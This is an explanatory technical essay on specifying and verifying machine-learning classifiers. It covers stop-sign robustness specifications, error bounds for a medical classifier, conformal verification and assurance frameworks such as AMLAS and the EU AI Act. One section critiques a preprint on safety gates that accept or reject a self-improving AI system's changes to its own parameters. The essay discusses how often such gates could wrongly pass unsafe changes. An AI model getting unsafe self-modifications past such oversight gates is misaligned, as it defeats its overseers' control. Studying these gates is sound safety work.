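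The term "safety holes", which Kezins and colleagues use for the failures, is too strong. The failing point is a corner of a box, and they acknowledge that they can't turn it back into a prompt. Some boxes also contained many harmless prompts. A single box for the GPT-2 classifier had a precision of 56 per cent, which means that between 44 and 65 of the 100 harmless test prompts fell inside, depending on how one reads their definition of precision. A classifier that correctly let those prompts through would fail the check. This objection doesn't apply to BERT, whose boxes excluded nearly all harmless prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the three, a single box contained only 23 per cent of the toxic prompts held back for testing, so even a proof would have covered few of them.

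If a classifier represents a toxic prompt the same way as harmless ones, a specification that draws a box around its internal values contains the same confusion. Such a specification can show how a network groups its inputs, but it is weak evidence that the grouping is right. Toxicity is also much harder to define than a stop sign, and whether anyone can specify harm for general AI systems is part of a larger dispute over proof.

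Language models can translate a written requirement into a formal one, but checking their output against a formal statement does not check the statement itself. In Tan's trial, an AI-written program for designing part of an aircraft wing passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Tan had fixed the checks beforehand, and the result is no evidence that they captured everything the part needs. FRET, a NASA tool, translates requirements from a structured form of ordinary language into logic, so an engineer can at least reread what went in. Tan thinks such tools help keep a specification faithful to what was meant but do not prove that it is.

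For a road sign, the strongest combination is probably a set defined by physical causes such as brightness and tilt, with limits that experiments with people have confirmed.

### Five checks on a stop-sign specification

In a hypothetical example, a carmaker's requirement reads: "The classifier must recognise a stop sign by a clear margin in any daylight, with the camera tilted by up to 10 degrees." An engineer formalises it using 200 reference photographs. For each one, software can vary the brightness t from −1 to 1 and the tilt r from −10 to 10 degrees. In every resulting picture, "stop" must lead each of the other 42 classes by more than 5.12 logits, a lead that guarantees a confidence above 80 per cent.

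The quickest check is for an empty set of inputs. The engineer deletes the output condition from the query and uses the verifier to search for any admissible input. If she has swapped the limits, so that r must be at least 10 and at most −10, no input is admissible. The full query then returns "unsatisfiable" for every network, which is also the result a valid proof would give. The shortened query returns "unsatisfiable" too, which reveals the mistake.

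She should also count how many real photographs the set contains, in case it is nearly empty. If she enters the tilt limit in radians (0.17) when the software expects degrees, the set contains only 35 of 2,000 stop-sign photographs from test drives. With the correct limit, it contains 1,480.

For the second check, *people label pictures at the edge of the set*, where the true class is most likely to change. The carmaker produces 300 pictures at the darkest, brightest and most tilted settings, mixes them with 300 unaltered photographs of various signs, and asks 20 people what they see. At t = −1, a third of the pictures are so dark that fewer than 70 per cent of the people agree on what they show. The engineer raises the lower limit of t to −0.8 and repeats the test, and every picture keeps its label.

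Tan's rule of thumb is that if none of n independent trials fails, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For 300 pictures chosen at random from the edge, that is about 1 per cent. This doesn't bound the worst case. In Tramèr and colleagues' study, at ε = 0.4, digits altered by hand changed people's answers more than twice as often as digits altered by the program, so someone should also try to produce a misleading picture on purpose. This is feasible with two settings, but much harder with thousands of independent pixels. The requirement also said "any daylight", and under the new limit the guarantee no longer covers the darkest part of it. The carmaker has to accept that gap openly or find another safeguard.

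The third check is to *plant known faults* in networks and see whether those networks fail the specification. The engineer makes one network that swaps "stop" and "yield", and another that always answers "stop" by a margin of 10. The swapped network fails, but the constant one passes because the specification covers only stop signs. So she adds reference photographs of other signs and requires some other class to score higher than "stop" on those, over the same range of brightness and tilt. A third faulty network, in which "stop" leads every class except "yield", would expose the confusion of "and" with "or" described earlier.

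*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses the same idea for text. A program that gives every text the same embedding is perfectly stable and completely useless. The proposed remedy measures two distances for each text x with embedding E(x):

R_inv = the largest distance from E(x) after an edit that keeps the meaning,

R_sig = the smallest distance from E(x) after an edit that changes it.

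The useful quantity is the gap R_sig² − R_inv². If rewordings move the embedding by at most 0.3 and changes of meaning move it by at least 0.5, the gap is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. For the constant embedding it is zero. Someone still has to decide which edits count as rewordings and which as changes of meaning. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* counts negation as a change of meaning, while Casadio and colleagues count it as an edit that should keep the class. Both choices can be right, since "Are you a robot?" and "Aren't you a robot?" should get the same disclosure.

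For the fourth check, *a second engineer writes the specification again* from the carmaker's sentence alone. A solver then looks for an input that one specification allows and the other excludes. It finds a picture from a camera that points 8 degrees upwards. The first engineer had taken "tilted" to mean rolling sideways, while the second had also included pointing up or down. Only the author of the sentence can settle this, and she meant both kinds of tilt, so the first specification was too narrow.

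A language model could produce the second version with little effort, but two models' errors are less independent than two people's might be. In 2025, Kim and colleagues, whom Tan cites, found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. If two engineers each miss a clause 10 per cent of the time, both miss it in 1 per cent of cases when their errors are independent, and in 10 per cent when their errors are perfectly correlated.

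The last check, *monitoring whether inputs stay admissible*, continues after deployment. The car's software estimates the brightness and tilt of every photograph and records whether both are within the limits. In November the share within the limits falls from 74 to 52 per cent because the sun is lower. The car must handle photographs outside the limits differently, for instance by slowing down. The carmaker also has people check whether the labels are still right on a random sample of photographs within the limits.

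### Errors that survive all five checks

Suppose nobody at the carmaker has thought of stickers. The requirement doesn't mention them, so both engineers leave them out, and none of the edge pictures or planted faults includes one. When a car photographs a stop sign with a sticker on it, the monitor records normal brightness and tilt and treats the picture as admissible, even though changing the brightness or tilt of a clean sign couldn't produce it. The random sample may eventually include such a picture, but only after cars have been driving past these signs for some time.

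A mistake that everybody shares is just as hard to find. If all the labellers misread a foreign sign in the same way, their agreement looks like strong evidence that they are right. A set with many dimensions may also contain exceptions that nobody looks at. A norm ball around one ImageNet photograph allows 150,528 values to change, and people can inspect only a few hundred of the resulting pictures.

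The requirement itself may also be wrong. A lorry on a motorway might be carrying a stop sign on its back to a building site. The classifier in the car behind recognises the sign by the required margin, and anyone would agree that it is a stop sign, so the car brakes hard. The specification matches exactly what the carmaker meant by the requirement, but the carmaker had assumed that a car should stop wherever its camera sees a stop sign.

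## Using a stated error trade-off where no proof can be had

Nobody can write down what every tumour looks like on a scan, so a hospital can't specify its classifier the way the carmaker specified brightness and tilt. The hospital can still decide how many mistakes it will accept and how many scans the classifier may pass on to a doctor, then test whether the classifier keeps to those limits. The test produces a claim about how often the classifier is wrong, with a stated risk that the claim is false.

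### Choosing the trade-off

A *selective classifier* can decline to answer and refer the case to someone else. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it answers. Declining the doubtful cases usually lowers the error rate on the rest, so the hospital has to decide how many referrals it will accept to avoid one error.

C. K. Chow published the best rule for this in 1970. Suppose an error costs e, a referral costs r and a right answer costs nothing. If the classifier's answer has a chance p of being right, answering costs e(1 − p) on average. Answering is therefore the cheaper choice when e(1 − p) ≤ r, which means

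p ≥ 1 − r/e.

If an error carries a loss of 100 and a referral a loss of 5, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 0.95. The loss for a referral has to include mistakes by the doctor who reads the referred scans. If the doctor gets 2 per cent of those scans wrong, that loss rises from 5 to 7 and the threshold falls to 0.93. The threshold applies to the real chance of being right, so an engineer can apply it to the classifier's confidence only if the classifier is calibrated.

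Suppose the hospital tries two thresholds on the same 10,000 scans. The classifier answers 95 per cent of them with a 1 per cent error rate at setting A, and 80 per cent with a 0.1 per cent error rate at the stricter setting B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans answered | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Errors | 95 | 8 |
| Referrals | 500 | 2,000 |
| Total cost if an error costs 100 | 12,000 | 10,800 |
| Total cost if an error costs 50 | 7,250 | 10,400 |

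B is cheaper in the first case and A in the second, and the two break even when an error costs about 86. Chow's rule gives the same figure. A answers 1,500 more scans than B and makes 87 more errors, an error rate of 5.8 per cent on those scans. At a cost of 86 per error, that comes to 5 per scan, the price of a referral. The hospital has to decide what an error costs, because that can't be worked out from the classifier or the test data.

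Even with the costs settled, 10,000 scans may be too few. A rate of 87 in 1,500 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.7 to 7.1 per cent, which includes the 5 per cent at which answering and referring cost the same. So although the test favours B when an error costs 100, it does not do so conclusively.

Costs can also be very hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver. They prefer to fix the error rate among answered cases and then maximise coverage. This avoids stating the costs explicitly, though choosing an error rate of 1 per cent over 0.1 per cent still implies a judgement about them.

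### Capping one kind of error

A single error rate gives a missed tumour the same weight as a false alarm. If 1 per cent of scans show a tumour, a classifier that clears every scan misses every tumour yet has an error rate of only 1 per cent.

*Neyman–Pearson classification* puts a cap on the worse error and then makes the other as rare as possible. It takes its name from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who showed in 1933 what the best test under such a cap looks like. It ranks cases by how much likelier their features are in one class than in the other, and applies a single cut-off. If the scores of healthy scans and tumours follow bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart, and the classifier may clear at most a share α of tumours, the largest share of healthy scans it can clear is

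Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + d),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With d = 3 and a cap of 1 per cent, it can clear 75 per cent of healthy scans. Tightening the cap to 0.1 per cent brings this down to 46 per cent. With d = 1, even the looser cap allows only 9 per cent, because the scores of the two classes overlap too much.

The curves for real scores aren't known, so the engineer has to set the cut-off from examples. A simple way is to collect 59 test tumours and clear only the scans that score lower for "tumour" than all of them. If 5 per cent of all tumours scored below some level, the chance that none of the 59 did would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. The hospital can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that it will clear fewer than 5 per cent of tumours. This claim doesn't depend on how common tumours are, but only tumours count towards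 the 59. To lower the limit from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the hospital would need 2,995 tumours, or about 300,000 scans if 1 per cent of them show a tumour.

### What a count of errors supports

The figure of 2,995 comes from the *exact binomial bound*. If a classifier's true error rate is b, the chance that it makes no error in n independent cases is (1 − b)ⁿ. For b = 0.001 and n = 2,995 this is just under 5 per cent, so 2,995 cases without an error support a rate below 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With k errors, the upper bound is the value of b that solves

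Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, with j running from 0 to k.

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n cases are errors. The table gives the number of cases needed at 95 per cent confidence.

| Errors seen | Rate below 1% | Rate below 0.1% | Rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 3.0 million |
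| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 6.3 million |

The true error rate can be higher than the observed one. Setting B made 8 errors in 8,000 answers, or 0.1 per cent, but this supports only the claim that its true rate is below 0.18 per cent.

The formula assumes the cases are independent. Ten scans of one patient are much less informative than scans of ten patients, and a minute of video from a car, at 30 frames a second, is closer to one case than to 1,800. The labels must also have a lower error rate than the one the engineer wants to establish. If one label in a thousand is wrong, even a perfect classifier will appear to make one error in a thousand, so a test for one in a million needs labels more accurate than almost anyone can supply. Retraining the classifier changes its weights, so the count has to start again from zero.

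### Thresholds tuned on the test data

The bound also assumes that the engineer fixed the threshold before looking at the test cases. Suppose she tries 20 classifiers, all slightly worse than the limit, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Twenty thresholds on one classifier share most of their cases, so the risk is smaller but can still be well above 5 per cent.

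The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it once on another. When there are too few labelled cases to split, the engineer has to use a stricter test to account for trying multiple thresholds on the same cases.

Geifman and El-Yaniv do this by dividing the permitted failure probability, δ, equally among the steps of a search. Their algorithm ranks the test images by the network's highest softmax confidence. These scores need no calibration because they only have to put the likelier answers first. The algorithm then uses binary search to look for the lowest threshold at which the binomial bound meets the target. With 5,000 images the search takes 13 steps, so each step uses δ/13.

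They tried it on CIFAR-10 with δ = 0.001 and a network that misclassifies about 6.5 per cent of images when it has to answer all of them. The first four columns give their results for three of their six targets. The last column gives the result of applying their formula to the counts they report.

| Target error | Coverage, fresh images | Error, fresh images | Reported bound | Recomputed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
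| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 1.99% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 4.91% | 5.8% |

The reported bounds look too low. For the 1 per cent target, the algorithm accepted 3,911 of about 5,000 images (78.2 per cent) and got 31 of those wrong (0.79 per cent). Even before any allowance for the search, this supports an error rate below 0.99 per cent with only about 88 per cent confidence, not the 99.9 per cent claimed. The sample may have been larger than reported, or the program may not have followed the formula. Error rates on fresh images did stay below the targets, so the thresholds are reasonable, but anyone who uses the method should recompute the bound.

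The correction may also be too small. The proof assumes the 13 thresholds were fixed in advance, but the result of each step determines the next threshold, so the search could have ended at any of thousands of thresholds.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by testing, for each threshold on a list drawn up beforehand, the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the limit. Each test gives a *p-value*, which for selective classification is the chance of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, if the true rate were exactly at the limit. A threshold passes if its p-value is below a cutoff, which can be set in two main ways.

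The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of thresholds. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds. Supporting an error rate below 1 per cent takes 299 answered cases without an error for a single threshold, and 986 for a list of 1,000 thresholds.

*Fixed sequence testing* tests each threshold at the full δ instead of dividing δ among them. The engineer fixes the order in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest, and stops at the first failure. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the p-values, in order, are 0.001, 0.004, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.02. The first three thresholds pass and the fourth fails, so testing stops before the fifth, even though its p-value is below 0.05. The procedure can accept a bad threshold only if it accepts the first bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most δ.

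The order of the thresholds needs some thought, because a very strict one placed first may accept so few cases that it can't pass even without an error, and the procedure then stops at the first step. Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images in their ImageNet experiment, which used a limit of 15 per cent and δ = 0.1. After testing, the user may use the same data to choose any threshold that passed, such as the one with the highest coverage.

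The method can also enforce several limits at once, by giving each setting the largest of its p-values. The hospital could cap both missed tumours and false alarms. In a CIFAR-10 experiment where an answer could list several classes, Angelopoulos and colleagues set limits of 5 per cent on ordinary images rejected as unfamiliar and 1 per cent on answers that left out the true class. With δ set to 10 per cent, their best procedure broke a limit in 10 per cent of 1,000 random splits of the data, which is the full failure rate that δ permits.

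*Conformal risk control*, a later method from some of the same researchers, gives a weaker promise in return for a looser test. It picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of test cases and α the limit. With 999 cases and a limit of 1 per cent, it allows 9 wrong answers, while the binomial test at 95 per cent confidence allows 4. The promise is that the rate will be at most α on average over all the test samples the hospital might have drawn. For the one sample it did draw, the rate may be higher.

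Conformal risk control also requires a measure of error that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The share of all cases that the classifier answers wrongly meets this requirement, but the error rate among answered cases can rise, because the number of answered cases falls too. The difference matters when coverage is low. A classifier that answers a fifth of all cases and gets 4 per cent of those wrong has answered only 0.8 per cent of all cases wrongly, so it meets a limit of 1 per cent on the first measure.

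### Conformal verifiers

Researchers have also applied this kind of counting to the input sets that verifiers work on. NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University, and its Python successor, n2v, normally compute every output a network can produce on a set of inputs. When the network is too large for that, both can instead use *conformal inference*, which ranks sampled values to bound the next one.

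*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure. The user first chooses a probability distribution over the admissible inputs, for instance one that makes them all equally likely. The tool builds a simple stand-in for the network and computes a set guaranteed to contain all the stand-in's possible outputs. It then runs both on many random inputs, measures how far apart their outputs are, and enlarges this set by one of the largest gaps. If no output in the enlarged set breaks the requirement, the tool reports that the requirement holds.

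In an earlier version, the stand-in was a small trained network, which often approximated the original poorly when many pixels could change. Hashemi and colleagues instead draw a convex shape around sampled outputs and clip every output to that shape, which requires no training. They developed this for networks that assign a class to every pixel, where separate guarantees for each pixel may not give a useful guarantee for the whole image. If a thousand pixels are each certified at 99.9 per cent, their 0.1 per cent chances of error could add up to 100 per cent, leaving no guarantee that all are right together. The enlarged set covers all the pixels at once.

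Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, applied the current version of NNV to TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in pictures. They picked three of the benchmark's 72 requirements at random, each with pixel changes of 1/255. The tool took about two minutes on each and reported that all three hold. These results are probabilistic. With at least 99.9 per cent confidence, the output for a new random input has at least a 99.9 per cent probability of lying in the computed set. This took 9,230 random inputs per requirement, the number the binomial formula gives if one input may exceed the chosen gap. If none may, 6,905 are enough.

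Plain sampling supports the same sort of claim for a single requirement fixed in advance. If 6,905 random inputs all meet the requirement, the user can be 99.9 per cent confident that fewer than one random input in a thousand violates it. The conformal method adds a set of outputs that the tool can check against further requirements or pass on to a later step of the analysis.

Unlike the hospital's test, neither method needs labels, because the requirement defines which outputs are acceptable. Sampling three million inputs only means running the network three million times. But the claim concerns random inputs from one set, usually the inputs close to a single picture, and all the adversarial examples in that set could lie within a thousandth of it. Tumlin and colleagues note that the computed set "may omit the outputs of some inputs". The tool still prints "UNSAT", as it does for a strict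 proof, and the 2026 competition's scoring rules, as Ladner and colleagues describe them, have no separate category for this weaker result. Users should therefore ask which mode produced the verdict.

### What the average leaves out

All these methods limit risk, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines as the loss averaged over the distribution of test cases. A proof instead covers each input in its set, so it holds regardless of how often each one occurs.

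A classifier can have a low overall error rate and still fail often for one group of patients. If all 8 of setting B's errors were in a rare type of tumour with 40 cases in the test, the classifier would miss a fifth of those tumours while its overall error rate stayed at 0.1 per cent. The hospital can set a separate limit for that group, but it would then need 2,995 cases from the group to support a rate below 0.1 per cent.

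The average error rate also changes with the mix of cases. Suppose the hospital tested 2,995 scans without an error, 150 of them from a new type of scanner, and then buys more of these scanners until they produce half of all scans. The 150 scans support only a claim that the error rate on the new type is below 2 per cent. For the new mix, the hospital can therefore claim only an overall error rate below about 1 per cent, where it could claim 0.1 per cent for the old mix.

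A simple rule gives the same answer. If no kind of case becomes more than w times as common, the overall error rate grows by a factor of at most w, because each kind of error occurs at most w times as often. The new scanner's share of cases rose from 5 to 50 per cent, so w is 10 and the bound rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Some conformal methods reweight the test cases to match the new mix. This corrects the estimate but doesn't make up for the missing evidence, since the 2,995 reweighted scans provide only about as much evidence as 570 scans drawn from the new mix.

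Neither the rule nor the reweighting helps with a kind of case that the test didn't contain, for which w is infinite. Both also assume that each kind of case is as hard as before. A new source can have a large effect, as when the German road-sign network did much worse on Chinese signs. Abstention prevents some of the extra errors only if the classifier is less confident on unfamiliar inputs, which it often isn't. The 2021 CIFAR-10 experiment also included a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which flagged more than 99 per cent of ImageNet pictures. Scans from a slightly different machine would be much harder to tell apart from the old ones.

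A low average error rate gives no protection against an attacker, because the attacker chooses the input. A classifier with an error rate of one in a million will fail every time if an attacker can find an input it gets wrong and keeps submitting it.

Where a proof shows that small changes to an image, including deliberate ones, will not alter a classifier's answer, an error count can add an estimate of how often the original answer is right. Network B, from the earlier comparison of two sign classifiers, misclassified 70 of the 7,200 photographs above its certified threshold. This supports an error rate below 1.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The figure needs no correction for tuning, because the threshold came from the proof and not from the photographs.

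### A claimed limit on classifiers as safety gates

Small error rates add up when a classifier makes the same decision many times. In a March preprint, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) claims that this sets a formal limit on what classifiers can do as safety gates. The claim concerns an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, with a gate that accepts or rejects each one.

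Write δₙ for the share of unsafe changes that the gate would accept at step n, and TPRₙ for the share of safe changes that it would accept. Scrivens wants the sum of all δₙ to be finite, so that the total risk stays bounded, and the sum of all TPRₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops improving. The main theorem rests on a standard inequality,

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, with β below 1,

where C depends on how different safe and unsafe changes look to the gate. Suppose δₙ falls as 1/n² and β is 2/3. TPRₙ can then be at most C/n^(4/3), and these values have a finite sum, so the gate can't meet both conditions.

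The theorem holds when δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. Scrivens notes that a classifier might meet both conditions on a slower schedule, such as 1/(n ln² n), and so adds a limit for any finite number of steps. Over N steps with a total risk budget of B, the sum of the TPRₙ is at most N times the Neyman–Pearson share given earlier, with α = B/N. For a million steps, a budget of 1 and d = 1, this limit is about 87, which Scrivens contrasts with 500,000 for a verifier.

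Both numbers depend heavily on their assumptions. The 500,000 assumes that the verifier accepts half of all safe changes. The 87 assumes a separation of one standard deviation. With a separation of five, the same formula gives almost 600,000, which exceeds the verifier's total. Scrivens reports separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three systems, but those figures are for particular features, and a gate using better ones could achieve a much larger separation. The formula also assumes the same two bell curves at every step, although Scrivens recommends it for cases where the distributions change.

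The larger problem is that the preprint doesn't clearly separate classifiers from verifiers. Scrivens's verifier starts from parameters θ₀ already shown to be safe with a margin m. If L limits how fast the behaviour can change with the parameters, every θ within a distance m/L of θ₀ is safe too, just as a classifier's margin certifies a radius around an image. The verifier accepts any change that stays within that distance. But the distance from θ₀ is a feature, and a gate that accepts whenever a feature is below a threshold is a classifier by the preprint's definition. The verifier is therefore a classifier that accepts no unsafe change and many safe ones, a combination the theorem supposedly rules out.

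The theorem holds only if unsafe changes can reach every region of feature space that safe changes can reach. The distance violates this assumption near θ₀. Scrivens lists perfectly separated classes as an exception, along with discrete parameters, short deployments and changes restricted in advance, but partial separation is enough to make an exception. The result shows only that a gate can't avoid errors if its features never clearly mark any change as safe. The conclusion that safety gates "should be built on verification, not classification" doesn't follow, although a feature backed by a proof is certainly better than one without.

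The preprint's largest experiment also relies more on sampling than its claim of zero false acceptances suggests. Scrivens fine-tuned GPT-2 through 147,456 added parameters and counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. Scrivens estimated the limit L from 100 random directions, with a safety factor of 5, rather than proving it, and so calls the result conditional. All 50 random changes tested inside the accepted region were safe, but by the binomial formula that supports only a failure rate below 5.8 per cent. For systems of up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens claims to have proved limits that avoid this condition.

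Repeated decisions remain a practical concern. If a gate will face a million unsafe proposals and its operator wants to expect no more than one acceptance, its false acceptance rate must be at most one in a million. To support that rate at 95 per cent confidence, the gate must reject every one of about three million independent unsafe test proposals, drawn from the same distribution as those it will meet in use. A system that keeps changing itself is unlikely to keep producing proposals from that distribution.

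## What assurance frameworks accept, and the dispute over proof

A carmaker with a margin proof, or a hospital with an error bound, still has to decide whether its classifier is safe enough to use, and usually has to convince a regulator too. To do this, engineers write an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The proof or bound is one piece of that evidence, and its weight depends on which claim it supports.

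### From a hazard to a margin

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build the part of the argument that concerns a learned component. The guidance, from the University of York, mainly suits models that learn from labelled data before deployment. Its six stages produce 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system.

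The first stage starts with the whole system and its hazards. Suppose the carmaker decides that its cars may miss at most one stop sign in 100,000. The car also has a map that lacks one stop sign in 100. If the map and the classifier fail independently, the classifier may miss one sign in 1,000. Hawkins and colleagues allow a redundant part like the map to make the requirement on the learned component less strict. They want engineers to consider human oversight in the same way, including people's tendency to trust a machine too much.

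Independence is a strong assumption here. The signs missing from the map may mostly be temporary ones at roadworks, which are also harder to recognise. If the classifier misses 5 per cent of those, the car misses one sign in 2,000, fifty times the limit, even though the classifier's overall miss rate may still be below one in 1,000.

In the second stage, engineers turn the component's share of the job into requirements on the model's outputs. These requirements must always cover performance and robustness. In the guidance's main example, the car has to identify pedestrians at a crossing. One requirement is that the box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Another is that the component must detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Two more are that it must work in all the lighting it will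 encounter and for any pose.

Error bounds are evidence for performance requirements, and margin proofs for robustness requirements. Hawkins and colleagues note that engineers usually can't measure a model's risk directly and so need measurable substitutes, such as robustness around a given input. But someone has to translate a phrase like "whatever the person's pose" into a set of admissible inputs before a verifier can use it, and the guidance acknowledges a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they manage to write down.

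AMLAS suggests checking the requirements themselves, either by expert review or by simulating a system that meets them. The simulation will be most informative if the simulated component makes every error the requirements permit. If the car brakes too late when every box is 10 per cent too large, the requirement is too weak, and the carmaker learns this before training anything.

The third stage requires the data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues describe a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure that was trained on data from patients who were 93.6 per cent male. They also cite a study of eye scans in which a model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists settled disagreements over the labels by discussion rather than by majority vote. A margin proof would leave both problems in place, because it takes the labels and the choice of examples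 as given.

Developers train and test the model in the fourth stage. In the fifth, they verify each requirement with data not used in development. AMLAS accepts formal proof at this stage but does not require it. In the last stage, developers integrate the model into the system and test them together, since some requirements, such as a limit on response time, depend on the hardware.

If verification fails, the developers may have to return to an earlier stage to collect more data, retrain the model or reconsider the requirement. This is sensible, but it also lets them shrink the input set until the proof succeeds. An assessor should therefore ask for earlier versions of the requirement and the reason for each change.

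### Standards and law

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has gone further than most regulators in considering formal proof. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's first usable guidance on machine learning, which covered systems that assist a person. A second issue in 2024 added systems that work with people as a team, as Tan explains. It organises the evidence in a W-shaped process, which extends the V-shaped diagram engineers use to pair each design step with a check.

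In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace also published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, a study of how proofs could supply some of this evidence. Its example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. The requirements included stability under small changes to the input and monotonicity, meaning that signs of greater wear must not lengthen the estimate. The network outputs a number rather than a class, so it has no margin, but stability is a similar requirement. EASA treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence and doesn't require them. According to Tan, ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard meant to define a development process for learned components in aircraft, is still a draft.

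ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers only formal methods. It explains how to choose and apply them to prove that a neural network is robust, but the user still has to decide which inputs the proof should cover and how much robustness the application needs. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It asks for an assurance argument but does not require formal proof.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, guard against adversarial examples. The article doesn't mention formal proof. A provider could offer a proof of a confidence margin as evidence of robustness, but would still have to argue that the level of robustness proved is appropriate.

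### A short assurance case

The table sets out a case for the hypothetical stop-sign classifier, using the limits on brightness and tilt from the earlier example.

| | Claim | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car misses fewer than one stop sign in 100,000 | the claims below |
| 2 | The classifier misses fewer than one in 1,000 | test data: 2,995 independent signs, no misses, 95% confidence |
| 3 | For 200 reference photographs, "stop" leads every other class by more than 5.12 logits at every permitted brightness and tilt | proof |
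| 4 | The lead survives rounding on the car's processor | proof, if the rounding bound is proved; otherwise test data |
| 5 | The verifier's verdict is right | test data, or a proof record checked by a second program |
| 6 | People still see a stop sign at the edges of the permitted set | test data |
| 7 | The car slows down when brightness or tilt is outside the limits | test data |
| 8 | The test signs and reference photographs resemble what the car will meet | judgement |
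| 9 | The map and the classifier fail independently | judgement |
| 10 | One miss in 100,000 is acceptable | judgement |

Deleting claim 3 wouldn't change the figure in claim 1, which comes from the test, the map and the assumption that they fail independently. But the 2,995 test signs may include very few that combine low sun with a steep tilt, and the proof covers every such combination for the 200 photographs, including the worst one. This makes it good evidence for a robustness requirement. For any other sign, the carmaker has to rely on claim 8.

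An assessor with limited time would probably learn more by examining claim 9 than by rerunning the verifier. The case also lacks a limit on false alarms, which matter because a car that brakes hard for a sign that isn't there can cause a collision. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying on a single measure can produce a system that passes its tests and still behaves badly.

Tan argues that proof, calibrated statistics and authorised human judgement give different kinds of guarantee that can't be ranked on a common scale. A case shouldn't blend them into one score, because a very strong proof of claim 3 does not strengthen a weak claim 9. A case also needs a rule for missing evidence. In Tan's aircraft-wing trial, some calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was not enough evidence that the calculation had settled on a stable answer. The workflow therefore referred the affected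 criteria to an engineer instead of counting them as passed. A carmaker could treat a verifier's "unknown" result in the same way.

Claim 7 follows an idea from Bloomfield and Rushby, whom Tan cites. They argued in 2025 that when engineers can give only weak assurance for a learned component, the rest of the system should compensate, for example through a simple, well-verified guard that checks the component while it runs.

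### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to make proof, or something close to it, the basis for trusting much more powerful systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that such a system should have a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Seshia is a co-author, and the scheme extends the one in his Verified AI paper.

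The world model allows the guarantee to cover the consequences of a network's output. A margin proof concerns only the relation between the network's inputs and outputs. It can establish that the answer stays "stop", but proving that the car stops would also require a model of the brakes, the road and other traffic.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

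| Part | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models fully audited by experts; 4: models proved consistent with physical law | 5: none needed, because the requirement holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 1: human judges; 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI; 3: hand-written, for limited properties; 6: hand-written and comprehensive | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
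| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 2: standard tests; 4: automated search for failures; 8: a known degree of coverage after a finite time; 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. By my reading of the scale, the stop-sign proof would have a level 9 verifier, if the verifier is sound, but only a level 3 specification. Its world model is little more than the software that changes brightness and tilt.

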